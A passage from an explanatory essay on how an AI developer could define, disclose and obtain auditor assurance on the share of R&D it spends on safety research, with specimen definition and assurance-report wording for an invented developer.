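The headline share rises from 5% to 7.1%, but the share falls if the developer applies either definition to both years. The developer did spend more dollars on safety, but its spending on the safety teams grew by only 4% while its research expense grew by 30%.

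The developer may have a good reason for the change, such as having decided that a stolen model would be as dangerous as a badly behaved one. The practitioner would consider that reason when deciding whether the new criteria were still neutral, but readers would need the earlier figure on the new basis either way. The document should therefore list each change with its date, explanation and dollar effect, and give the previous year's share under both definitions.

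The same applies to less visible changes. The developer could produce a similar rise without changing the list of activities by replacing its rule for mixed work, moving a team into the safety division or switching from average cost to rental prices.

### Confidential projects and the people consulted

Developers will want to keep some research secret, and details of their security spending could help attackers. But the practitioner would be unlikely to accept criteria that let the developer leave out whatever it considered sensitive. The invented developer could withhold the description of a secret project but still count its cost in the right line. It should then disclose how many descriptions it withheld and the total cost of those projects. Few readers would worry if $10 million of the $500 million was secret, but more might if it was $300 million.

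Dean and Larsen propose publishing descriptions of about 30 non-secret projects from the non-capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. Random selection prevents a company from describing only its most impressive safety work. Weighting by compute makes the sample more likely to include large projects, where a wrong classification would change the figure most. The invented developer could weight its sample by cost instead, to give research that relies mainly on people a fair chance of appearing.

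The developer should also name in the document the groups it consulted about the definition and explain what it did with their advice. For example, it might report that two investors and a group of outside researchers asked for security to be a separate line, and that it agreed. That would give a practitioner some evidence that the definition met users' needs, while a general statement that the developer had consulted experts would tell readers very little. Disclosing the requests it refused would be at least as informative.

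An annual public report might be a good place to publish the figure. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out how the company defines success against its charter and ends with a commentary from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. Such a commentary could include a view on the definition of safety spending, but it would not replace the views of investors or outside researchers.

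Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose the figure somewhere that misreporting carries penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish, and later move the disclosure into financial reports or make it a direct legal requirement. The full rules could go in a separate document, as Philip Morris International did with its protocol, if the document were public and the figure linked to the correct version.

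### Specimen wording

A short definition for the invented developer might read as follows:

> Safety research spending is the part of our research and development expense that paid for interpretability research, research on overseeing and controlling AI systems, and tests for dangerous capabilities. It includes salaries, share awards, outside contracts, computing at our average cost, and overhead allocated by headcount. It excludes security, monitoring of AI agents, and any project whose results we used to make a model more capable. We report the costs of security, monitoring and mixed post-training separately. The safety research share is safety research spending divided by our total research and development expense for the same year, and it does not measure how safe our models are.

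In this example, the safety teams do all of the listed work and nothing else, so the definition gives $500 million and 5%. The label is "safety research" because "safety spending" could suggest that the figure includes security. The rule about a project's results would need more detail, such as how long after the project ends the developer must keep checking whether it has used the results.

If the practitioner gave limited assurance, the central part of the report might be:

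> We carried out a limited assurance engagement on the Company's table of safety research spending for year one, including the safety research share of 5% and the separate costs of security, monitoring and mixed post-training. Based on the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the Company did not prepare the table, in all material respects, in accordance with its published basis of preparation. The Company wrote the basis of preparation. Other reasonable definitions would give materially different shares, and the Company shows several of them beside the table. Our work included testing how the Company classified a sample of projects. We did not assess the quality of the research or whether it made any AI system safer.

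A full report would need other parts, such as a summary of the work and a statement of how limited assurance differs from reasonable assurance. The specimen's second paragraph goes beyond a bare conclusion, but there is a precedent in one of the model reports by the IAASB's staff. Its section on inherent limitations includes a warning that different acceptable methods may make companies' supply-chain emissions hard to compare.

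The specimen covers the whole table so that readers have assurance on the amounts they need to calculate the other shares. The IAASB's guidance on ISAE 3000 allows an engagement to cover a single metric, so the developer could in principle ask for assurance on only the 5%. The practitioner would still have to test the boundary between safety work and everything else.

The developer could also pay for a higher level of assurance where that was most practical. According to the IAASB's implementation guide, one report under ISSA 5000 can combine reasonable assurance on some information with limited assurance on the rest. If that standard applied, the practitioner could give reasonable assurance on salaries and outside contracts and limited assurance on the division of mixed work. The report would have to make clear which level applied to which information, because readers might otherwise assume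 that the whole headline figure had reasonable assurance.

### Which objections the disclosures answer

Readers who only want to understand the figure would get most of what they need from the list of activities, the rules for mixed work and the stated denominator. If OpenAI had named the activities that counted toward its 20% pledge and given a schedule for the four years, a practitioner could at least have checked its progress against them.

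The reconciliation and the price of computing only partly address the concern that nobody can trace the figure to audited accounts, because the audited total does not show how much of it was spent on safety.

The alternative shares, the restated comparatives and the random sample of projects would be most useful to critics who expect the developer to pick a flattering definition. With these, an outsider could see that the 20% figure depended on $1,200 million of mixed work, or that a rise from 5% to 7.1% came from adding security. But the developer would still write the rules for assigning projects to each line and choose the headline share, which is the only one many readers would see.

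Disclosures about cost would still not show whether the research was any good. To judge that, readers would need other evidence, such as published results or reviews by outside researchers.

Comparing developers would also remain difficult. Business Today reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that AI companies have no standard method for measurements like these. If two developers both published the separate lines, a reader could remove security from each and compare the remainder, which would be better than comparing headline totals. But the two might pay different prices for the same chips, award shares on different terms and disagree about whether testing a chatbot for harmful answers is safety research.

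### If the criteria fail

If a developer can't write rules that different people apply consistently, the practitioner would normally have to turn down the assurance engagement. The developer could still hire the practitioner for agreed-upon procedures, in which the two agree on specific checks and the practitioner reports the findings from each, without giving a conclusion or any assurance on the figure as a whole. The checks have to be precise enough for the practitioner to describe the findings objectively, so "review whether safety spending is reasonable" would be too vague.

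For the invented developer, the practitioner might agree to:

- compare the $10,000 million with the audited accounts
- match the salaries of 50 people on the safety teams to payroll records
- recalculate the cost of 100 million chip-hours at $2 each
- compare 30 project descriptions with the compute logs

The report might then state that the first three checks found no differences, but that the logs for four of the 30 projects showed that the teams were also training a model for release. The practitioner would leave readers to decide whether this made the 5% share wrong, and they would need to know how the developer had chosen the 30 projects.
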